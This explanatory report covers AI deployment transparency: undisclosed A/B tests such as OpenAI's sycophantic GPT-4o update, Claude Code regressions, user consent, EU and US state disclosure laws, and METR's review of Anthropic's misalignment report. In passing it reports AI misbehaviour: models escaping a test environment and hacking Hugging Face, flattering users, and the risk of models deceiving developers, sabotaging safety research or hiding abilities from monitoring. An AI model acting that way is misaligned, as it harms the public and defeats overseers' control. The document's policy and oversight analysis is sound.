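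OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not mention the A/B test or the staff who had noticed something odd, so a reader could easily have concluded that nobody had seen a warning sign. OpenAI disclosed both on May 2.

The second explanation is much better, but it omits how many users took part in the test, how long it lasted, how strongly they preferred the new version and whether they knew about the test. OpenAI says the test lacked the right signals. It may also have been too short, since people can enjoy flattery for a while before it harms them. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that many medical trials need to follow people for much longer than technology companies' A/B tests do.

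### What OpenAI has announced since

In its note on the April 25, 2025 update, OpenAI described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". In May, it promised to announce all updates to ChatGPT's models, including "subtle" ones, and to explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that by August 2026 the company had largely kept the first part of the promise. It announced some very small changes, including one in March 2026 that reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". One lapse came in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini after its monitoring detected more flagged content. The notes had not previously mentioned that version, which had been live for less than a week. ChatGPT's safety router, which OpenAI called a test, was another lapse that September.

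On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 at two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. OpenAI reported this in the notes on February 4, where it also said that it had shortened the "Extended" setting by accident. People who had chosen longer thinking therefore got less of it for 25 days. OpenAI keeps separate notes for ChatGPT, so it may have announced some of these changes there.

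OpenAI has done worse at disclosing limitations. In June 2025, it warned that a voice update might reduce audio quality and occasionally produce sounds resembling advertisements. A few days later, it listed what o3-pro could not do. No later entry up to August 2026 has a limitations section. In August 2024, OpenAI said that measuring and describing changes in a model's behaviour was still a research problem. That difficulty is a fair excuse for describing a change vaguely, but OpenAI can always give the date of the change.

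On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* came closer to disclosing who receives what, warning that "some Plus and Pro users" might see a different default model and effort level from others. The note didn't explain how OpenAI chose those users or whether it was comparing the two groups.

### Experiments, rollouts, settings and bugs

Users often can't tell an experiment from other kinds of change. In a gradual rollout, the company gives some people the new version first, as in an experiment, but it has already decided to launch and is watching for faults. In a configuration change, the company changes a setting, often for everyone at once. A bug is an unintended change. In each case, a user may notice only that today's answers are worse than yesterday's, or worse than a colleague's.

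Users of Claude Code ran into this problem in spring 2026. Goldman reported a wave of complaints from developers, who said that changes Anthropic had made quietly had degraded the tool. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three causes, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Dates in 2026 | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Configuration change |
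| March 26 to April 10 | Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | Bug |
| April 16 to April 20 | The system prompt limited most final answers to 100 words | Configuration change |

Anthropic had announced the first change in a message inside the product. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The second change was meant to save time and money by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the software delete it on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop.

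By Anthropic's account, none of the three was an experiment, but experiments made the bug harder to find. One internal experiment affected how messages queued. Another changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, even with full access to its own records, so its customers had little chance of finding it.

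Users can also mistake an experiment for a change of policy. On April 22, Anthropic's pricing page stopped listing Claude Code as part of the $20-a-month plan, which suggested that new customers would have to pay at least $100 a month. Anthropic's head of growth then said on X that the company was testing the change on about 2% of new individual sign-ups. He later said that changing the public page had been a mistake. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month*, complained that he had wasted an hour working out what had happened.

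Only an experiment gives the company a scientific reason to delay telling users. The company can announce a rollout or a new setting when it arrives without spoiling any comparison. It can't announce a bug in advance, but it can publish the dates once it has found the cause, as Anthropic did. Anthropic also promised more gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less capable. These should expose fewer people to faults, but they will lengthen the period when customers are using different products under the same name.

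### Two teams and one test

Suppose two research teams give a chatbot the same 200 questions in the same week. The first team's account is in group A of an undisclosed experiment, and the chatbot answers 140 questions correctly, or 70%. The second team's account is in group B, and its score is 120, or 60%. The standard error of the difference is:

*√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) = about 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points*

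The gap of 10 points is about 2.1 standard errors. If both teams had used the same product, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 3.5% of the time. The second team would reasonably report that it failed to replicate the first team's result, even though both teams had measured correctly.

Repeating the test wouldn't help if each team reused its own account, because the account would stay in its group. The first team would get about 70% again and become more confident in that figure. If each team spread its questions over many accounts, half of them in each group, both would get about 65%, which describes neither version.

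A commenter on *Please do not A/B test my workflow* (ramoz, 2026) argued that hidden tests ruin research on whether Claude Code helps an organisation in the long run, because anyone could dismiss a bad result by saying that the organisation had been in the wrong group. This is a serious problem for a study of one organisation, but the claim is overstated for a study of many, which would average over the groups. If each answer carried a code for its experimental group, the two teams could find the explanation in minutes.

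### Consent

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reports that they were testing whether the comments could change people's minds, and did not disclose the experiment while it was running. Some comments were written as if by rape survivors or Black opponents of Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that a second AI searched people's old posts for clues to their age, race and politics, to make the comments more persuasive to them.

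The forum's moderators complained to the university. The moderators said the university formally warned the lead researcher but defended the project as yielding "important insights" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers decided not to publish their results.

Facebook had caused a similar outcry in 2014. *Informed consent in social media research* (Chiong, 2014) describes how researchers changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds. People who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words themselves. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that the users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms, and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The journal that published the study also expressed concern, but its editor noted that a private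 company did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US government's policy for protecting people in research (quoted in Chow, *Journal responds after controversial Facebook emotion study*).

Both studies differ from an ordinary product test. The Zurich researchers deceived people who had not chosen to talk to an AI. Facebook's researchers were studying a general question about emotions, not choosing a news feed to launch. ChatGPT's users at least knew they were using an AI, and OpenAI was choosing a version it hoped would suit them.

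KevinMD (2014) argued that the risks are probably greater when a company experiments for its own purposes and keeps the findings private, yet such tests attract less criticism than published research. A company that wants to avoid a scandal therefore has a reason not to publish. The flattering GPT-4o could plausibly affect someone's mood at least as much as a rearranged news feed, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

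A good defence of testing is that companies also experiment on people when they launch an untested change, only without a comparison group. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often judge a test of two policies more harshly than either policy alone. Its 16 studies asked 5,873 participants to judge either a single policy or a test of two. In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety steps. The average rating was 3.93 out of 5 for printing the steps on doctors' badges and 4.35 for putting them on posters, but only 2.74 for randomly assigning patients to one or the other. In the four studies where the team analysed participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained about a lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer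 than 1% of those who read about a single policy. But patients had no more say when the director imposed the badges on everyone.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation for people's aversion to experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that gives people one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody minds experiments. When the researchers allowed for this in seven of the nine kinds of scenario, the aversion disappeared.

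Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) answered in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the test below whichever policy they liked least, but 37% ranked the test as the best option. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) continues the dispute, replying to a team that reproduced the effect with an original scenario but not consistently with new ones. Some people probably do dislike experiments as such, though how many seems to depend on how the experiment is described. None of the scenarios that Meyer's and Heck's teams used involved a chatbot.

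The defence fits the GPT-4o update fairly well. OpenAI tested the flattering model on a small number of people and then launched it to the rest, without asking either group. A law that required consent for tests but not for launches would encourage companies to skip the tests. But the defence is weaker once a company suspects that one version is worse, as some of OpenAI's staff did before the launch. People in a small test are also less protected in one respect, because they may each assume that the problem is theirs alone. When OpenAI changed the model for everyone, users could compare experiences and complain publicly.

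### When to tell users

The least demanding option is for the company to state in its terms of service that it runs tests. This doesn't spoil the tests, but users learn almost nothing from it about any particular answer.

More specific notice can change the result, because people may behave differently when they know they are being studied. Researchers can design experiments to account for this, which they call the *Hawthorne effect*. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes an experiment on whether a warning about fact-checkers made state legislators more truthful. Some legislators received the warning, some received no letter, and some received a neutral letter saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. The neutral letter let the researchers separate the effect of the warning from the effect of legislators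 knowing they were being studied.

OpenAI could have told both groups of users that they were in a test. That might have changed how they rated answers, but probably by a similar amount in each group. Telling one group that its version might agree with them too readily would have spoiled the comparison, because those users would have discounted the praise. So a company can usually tell users that a test is under way, and needs to delay only describing the versions.

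Anthropic did something similar in a study of whether people notice dangerous commands from a coding assistant. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the 1,053 paid testers knew Anthropic was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. They caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and telling them the study's full purpose beforehand would have ruined the result.

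The company could tell users which test group they are in by putting a neutral code on each answer, such as "test 418, group B". Users could compare codes online and perhaps guess what they meant, which might bias some tests. For those tests, the company could store the code in the user's history and reveal it when the test ends.

The codes would be most useful with a public register. Before a test, the company would enter the test's start date, the share of users involved, the main measurement and the conditions for stopping early. Afterwards it would add the result and its decision. Without a register, a company could publish only the results it liked, and outsiders wouldn't know what was missing. If an early entry would reveal an unreleased feature, the company could publish a hash of the entry at the start and the text at the end. Anyone could then check that the company hadn't changed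 the measurement after seeing the data.

A register would only need to list the tests that change a model's answers, including tests of its prompt, its thinking time or the choice of model. A register of every test would be too long to read. Another commenter on the ramoz thread estimated that a big technology company runs about 10,000 experiments at once, many of them on details such as font sizes.

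Delayed disclosure works well for most of these tests. The two research teams could look up their codes and explain the gap, and someone who had disliked a chattier version could find out why it had appeared. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* advises researchers to take particular care over the lack of consent in A/B tests on sensitive topics. It suggests getting informed consent or, where advance disclosure would distort the experiment, explaining the experiment to participants at the end. But when a test could affect medical advice or someone's emotional state, an explanation at the end isn't enough by itself, because a person may act on a harmful answer before the test is over.

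Such a test should start with volunteers. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether treatment A or B is better and asking whether they would help find out. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before a launch. But volunteers are probably more enthusiastic about AI than other users and may include fewer people in distress. The company would still need to learn how the new version affects everyone else.

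Before a test moves on to ordinary users, someone outside the product team should check that it measures harm as well as approval, and should be able to stop it. An ethics committee assessed the Zurich study, but its recommendations weren't binding. OpenAI has promised to let concerns like those of its expert testers block a launch even when the A/B results look good, but its own employees still decide whether a concern is serious enough.

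## What EU and US state laws require developers to tell regulators and the public

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain the main disclosure rules for developers of the most advanced models. The rules mainly aim to prevent catastrophes, such as biological attacks planned with an AI's help, so a company has to report much more about how people could misuse its model than about how its service produced a particular answer. None of the three requires a company to tell users that they are in an A/B test.

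### Which developers the rules cover

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can meet these duties by signing the voluntary Code. Those that don't sign must explain how they comply by other means. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it for about five to 15 companies. They warned, in a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

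California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York uses the same definitions. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

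SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a training compute threshold to determine which models they cover, but compute is only a rough measure of danger. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a very capable model below the threshold, and neither law would apply to it. Outsiders also can't easily check which models are above the threshold. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027, to recommend any changes to the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

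### What the EU's AI Office receives

A company that signs the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model, the versions on sale and the differences between them. It also explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgment would no longer hold. The company must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test so the office can judge the results itself.

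The office gets this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Companies publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. Under this tiered disclosure, the office would receive a description of a classifier like Fable 5's and its limitations, while a biologist whose questions kept triggering the classifier might see only a general summary.

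The office can also request a detailed description of how a model fits into the systems built around it, including how the software components feed into one another. A company that answered fully would probably have to describe its router. But it only has to describe what it knows, which may exclude much of what its business customers build.

A company must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's safety case. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish updating the report before releasing the change. Such a rule might not have caught the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's tests had given it little reason to think anything was wrong.

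The Code also has a transparency chapter, which includes a form that marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (Oliver and Bommasani, *Transparency Chapter*). Downstream providers are companies that build products on someone else's model, and they need some facts that the public doesn't.

### One model, many prompts

Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the Model Report to include a behaviour specification. The specification must give the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

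That last phrase is in the singular, but a company can run one model under many prompts. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, uses Grok 4 as an example. In the chat product, xAI instructed the model to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain political questions, but the API prompt had no such instruction. An official who received only the API prompt would have missed an instruction that may reduce the risk of political manipulation.

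Chan argues that companies must submit the prompts for all of their own systems that use the model, such as the website, mobile apps and API. He reasons that the specification exists to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and one of several prompts may not be enough for that. This is his interpretation, and a company could point to the singular wording to argue that one prompt is enough. The office could still request the other prompts as part of the description of how the model fits into larger systems.

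Even on Chan's reading, the Code probably doesn't cover prompts that other companies write, since a developer can't foresee them before it releases the model. The AI Office would therefore not receive the instructions in a hospital's chatbot. The Code probably doesn't cover notes like the ones WhatsApp hid in its help pages either, because its definition of a system prompt includes only material the model receives before a user interaction begins.

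The Code doesn't settle how detailed the principles have to be, either. For example, a rule against helping people obtain biological weapons leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them. Chan thinks the Code requires any detail that could significantly affect systemic risk, but not an explanation of how the model should resolve every possible conflict between principles. OpenAI's Model Spec contains more than 30 principles, which makes hundreds of pairs, and most conflicts between them have little to do with catastrophe.

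Checking the prompts is harder than collecting them. Chan suggests that the AI Office ask companies whether the submitted prompts are current, compare them with leaked ones, and ask for evidence of the procedures that prevent unauthorised changes. Only the last step would have helped much with Grok, whose maker twice blamed an unauthorised change in 2025.

A July 2025 US executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. It lets vendors disclose a system prompt, a specification or test results as evidence, and directs officials to avoid demanding weights where practicable. This is reasonable, because an official can read a prompt to see whether the vendor told the model to favour one side, but would need extensive testing to learn anything from the weights. But a neutral prompt doesn't prove that a model is neutral. Grok 4, for example, searched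 for Elon Musk's opinions without being told to.

### What California and New York make public

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all of this information.

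Large developers must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. The leading companies had already written such documents voluntarily. SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks, but they may change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

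SB 53 lets companies redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Requiring such descriptions would also be useful for published system prompts, because readers would at least know that something was missing. This rule has less effect on risk assessments, because SB 53 requires only summaries of them, and a company can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without redacting anything.

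SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. Showing "GPT-5.5" on the screen while a smaller model answers would not break this rule.

New York's law is now very similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, a phrase that California's law does not contain. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, and those that are privately held must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more.

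The most important difference may be that New York's new office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, can write further rules. It may consider requiring companies to report or publish more information if this would improve safety and transparency. California's legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to add such requirements.

The table compares the three regimes on the seven deployment facts. The EU column includes the AI Office's powers under the AI Act.

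| Deployment fact | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | AI Office gets a description of the model and can demand access for testing | Public framework covers how the company secures unreleased weights | Same as SB 53 |
| Model identity | AI Office gets a description of the versions on sale | Public gets the release date and intended uses of each new frontier model | Same as SB 53 |
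| Routing | AI Office can request a description of how the system's parts work together | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| System prompts | AI Office gets them | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Classifiers | AI Office gets a description and the limitations; the public may get a summary | Public framework covers the general approach to safeguards | Same as SB 53 |
| Steering interventions | AI Office gets a description if the intervention is a safety measure | Public gets a description only if it counts as a general restriction on use | Same as SB 53 |
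| Experiments | No specific rule; a major change can require an updated report | No specific rule; a substantially modified model requires a new report | Same as SB 53 |

Most of the gaps exist because all three regimes regulate models, while routing, prompts, filters and experiments belong to the systems around them. Under the Code, the AI Office gets some of this information because a system's architecture affects how well safeguards work. But none of the three regimes requires an event notice. The AI Act separately requires some services to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but a nurse who asks one about a dose still can't find out which model answered.

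### When something goes wrong

Under the EU Code, the deadline for an initial incident report depends on the type of harm and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. California allows 15 days for any "critical safety incident". New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Both states require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

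The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. In the two states, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm generally counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

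This definition failed its first major test in summer 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The EU Code lists cyberattacks among the breaches that companies must report within five days, and it applies throughout a model's life, including before release.

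If a hospital nurse followed a chatbot's wrong answer and her patient died, the EU Code would apparently require the developer to report the death within ten days of learning about it. Neither state law would require a report, because one death from bad advice is not a catastrophe or a loss of control.

The public learns little from these reports because SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt them from public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Secrecy makes sense until the company has fixed a flaw, but neither state requires a fuller public account afterwards.

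### Models that only employees use

A transparency report isn't due until a model's public release, but developers increasingly use their most capable models internally, for instance to automate AI research. The Hugging Face hack showed that a model can cause harm outside the company before any customer has used it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly fill this gap with confidential reports. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York must agree to any change. Neither law specifies what the summary should contain, so a few reassuring paragraphs might be enough to comply.

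In 2026, researchers proposed a fuller list that would let a state official know what the internal model can do (capabilities), what employees let it do (usage), which safeguards apply (safety mitigations) and who can stop it (governance). They intended the list for both system cards and confidential reports, and considered how to limit the risks of disclosing each item. The usage category seems especially valuable, because the same model is much more dangerous when it has permission to change the company's own code than when it answers questions in a chat window. Outsiders also can't get this information by testing a product.

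An official with the full list could notice that a company had given a model more freedom without adding safeguards. A summary of the company's conclusions would show this only if the company had noticed it too.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 little more than a month after the law took effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, from which OpenAI was rerouting some Codex users to GPT-5.2. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

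The group built its case from OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the launch.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the new model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

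Outsiders could make this complaint only because the framework was published. They could compare a promise with a risk rating and a system card and find an apparent contradiction, but they could not check OpenAI's claim about autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of completing tasks independently. Settling the disagreement would take the detailed results of the indirect tests, which SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish.

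California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed.

OpenAI's reading may be what it originally meant, but publishing the clarification with the model was poor practice. A promise restrains a company very little if the company can explain what it meant after seeing the test results. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since loose commitments are harder to break. New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" may reduce this problem.

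The complaint did not concern the rerouting, and no rule in SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the developers it affected.

### Penalties and staff

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is therefore €600 million. A company of that size could treat California's fine as a small business expense, though a lawsuit would still bring bad publicity and might force it to hand over documents.

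Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, require corrective measures and obtain access to models for testing. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by August 26 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Commission still calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", so it probably won't issue fines soon.

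The European Commission's AI Office may not have enough people to check what it receives. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. A single Model Report can cover dozens of tests, and the office may also have to compare the prompts developers submit with the ones in use.

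California's SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risk when they report violations or serious dangers. These employees could reveal that a developer does not follow its own framework, which outsiders could not discover by reading the document. The RAISE Act contains no matching protection.

### Whether mandatory disclosure works

Before these laws took effect, disclosure was mostly voluntary, and it seems to have been getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

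The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the 100 indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, whereas every company had submitted a report in 2024. Six companies that they scored in both years lost an average of 15.5 points, from two for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, though the new indicators affected those scores too. The clearest evidence comes from individual disclosures, such as AI21 Labs' training compute and energy use, which it published in 2024 but not in 2025. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

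A legal duty could reverse the decline and still achieve little. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three ways in which disclosure laws fail. They studied laws on training data, but the problems apply to deployment facts by analogy. (Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both this paper and the Index and helped lead the drafting of the Code's transparency chapter, so the three aren't fully independent.)

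A *specification gap* exists when the information a law requires can't serve the law's purpose. California's SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, and it has a gap even for that purpose. For example, the Midas Project needed test results but got a summary. The gap would be much larger if the law were meant to help users judge an AI service, because users learn which languages a model supports but not whether that model wrote the answer they received.

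An *enforcement gap* exists when nobody can check whether a disclosure is accurate. Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking that a company used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder. An official could compare a submitted system prompt with a sample of server logs, but would have to search all of the company's products to be sure that no other prompt existed. Outside auditors could do some of this work, though neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires companies to hire them.

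An *outcome gap* exists when accurate information changes nothing. Most people don't read disclosures or can't use them, and a company can publish a risk and carry on as before. But a few expert readers can be enough to bring about a change, as when their criticism led Anthropic to make its hidden safeguard visible. Those readers were also customers who could choose other models. A patient whose hospital has picked the chatbot has much less influence, so she depends more on a regulator's power to order changes.

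### The cost for small companies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a financial interest in lighter rules because it invests in startups, argues that disclosure laws hurt startups most. Perault makes the firm's case in *AI Model Facts*, arguing that companies have to spend money on getting every detail right because they can be penalized for an incomplete or mistaken disclosure. A startup may have no lawyers, while a large platform may employ thousands, and the cost multiplies if each state requires something different.

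The objection is strong against broad mandates but weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. These laws require only companies with over $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and risk summaries, and the civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules apply only to those companies. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model must still publish the short transparency report and report critical incidents. The EU Code lets smaller companies give less detail.

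Perault proposes a brief fact sheet instead. It would list the model's release date, supported languages, results on standard tests, training data cutoff, and the location of the company's headquarters. Much of this resembles California's short report. He would exempt startups that adapt someone else's open model, because they may not know how the original developer trained it. That is a good reason not to ask them about training data, but the exemption would also have excused Cursor from naming Kimi K2.5, even though Cursor knew which model it had adapted and could have said so in a few words.

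He also argues that many disclosure mandates violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Courts have generally let the government compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked a California law that required companies to assess how their products might expose children to harmful material, because the assessments forced them to express opinions. The court held that these free-speech limits apply even when only the government receives the document.

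This argument is stronger against required risk assessments than against required disclosure of most deployment facts. Predicting whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe involves judgment, so a company could argue that the state is forcing it to take a position. The company's own software already records facts such as which model answered, when a prompt changed and whether a fallback occurred.

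## What a confidential outside review adds: METR and Anthropic's risk report

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, but some of the evidence appears only in an internal version. In one section, Anthropic claims that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through *misalignment* was low, where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic let the evaluation non-profit METR check this claim against the internal version, and METR published its review on October 20.

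### What METR read and what it concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their work "relatively lightweight". They could check Anthropic's conclusions against the evidence in the report, but they couldn't search the company's records for evidence the report had left out.

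Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, and says that none of these changes altered a conclusion.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

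METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters at least as much as the agreement. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the agreement becomes less reassuring with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same. A summary that reported the agreement without the reason would be accurate but misleading.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, and said so publicly without revealing the examples. Tiered disclosure succeeded here, because the public learned that the open version made the monitoring look too strong, while an attacker learned very little. But readers can't tell how large the difference was, or whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusion from the examples.

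The veto over publication is also a problem, even though it wasn't used. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three most critical, the public would be misled even if the other seven were honest. METR's statement about redactions covers only its own review, so other reviews in the industry could still have been blocked. A company could largely remove this doubt by announcing each review when it begins, because people would notice if one never appeared.

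### When the best evidence is redacted

Anthropic had already changed the terms for later work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that there were six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their published conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

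On November 5, METR published two documents from a high-access assessment, both about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

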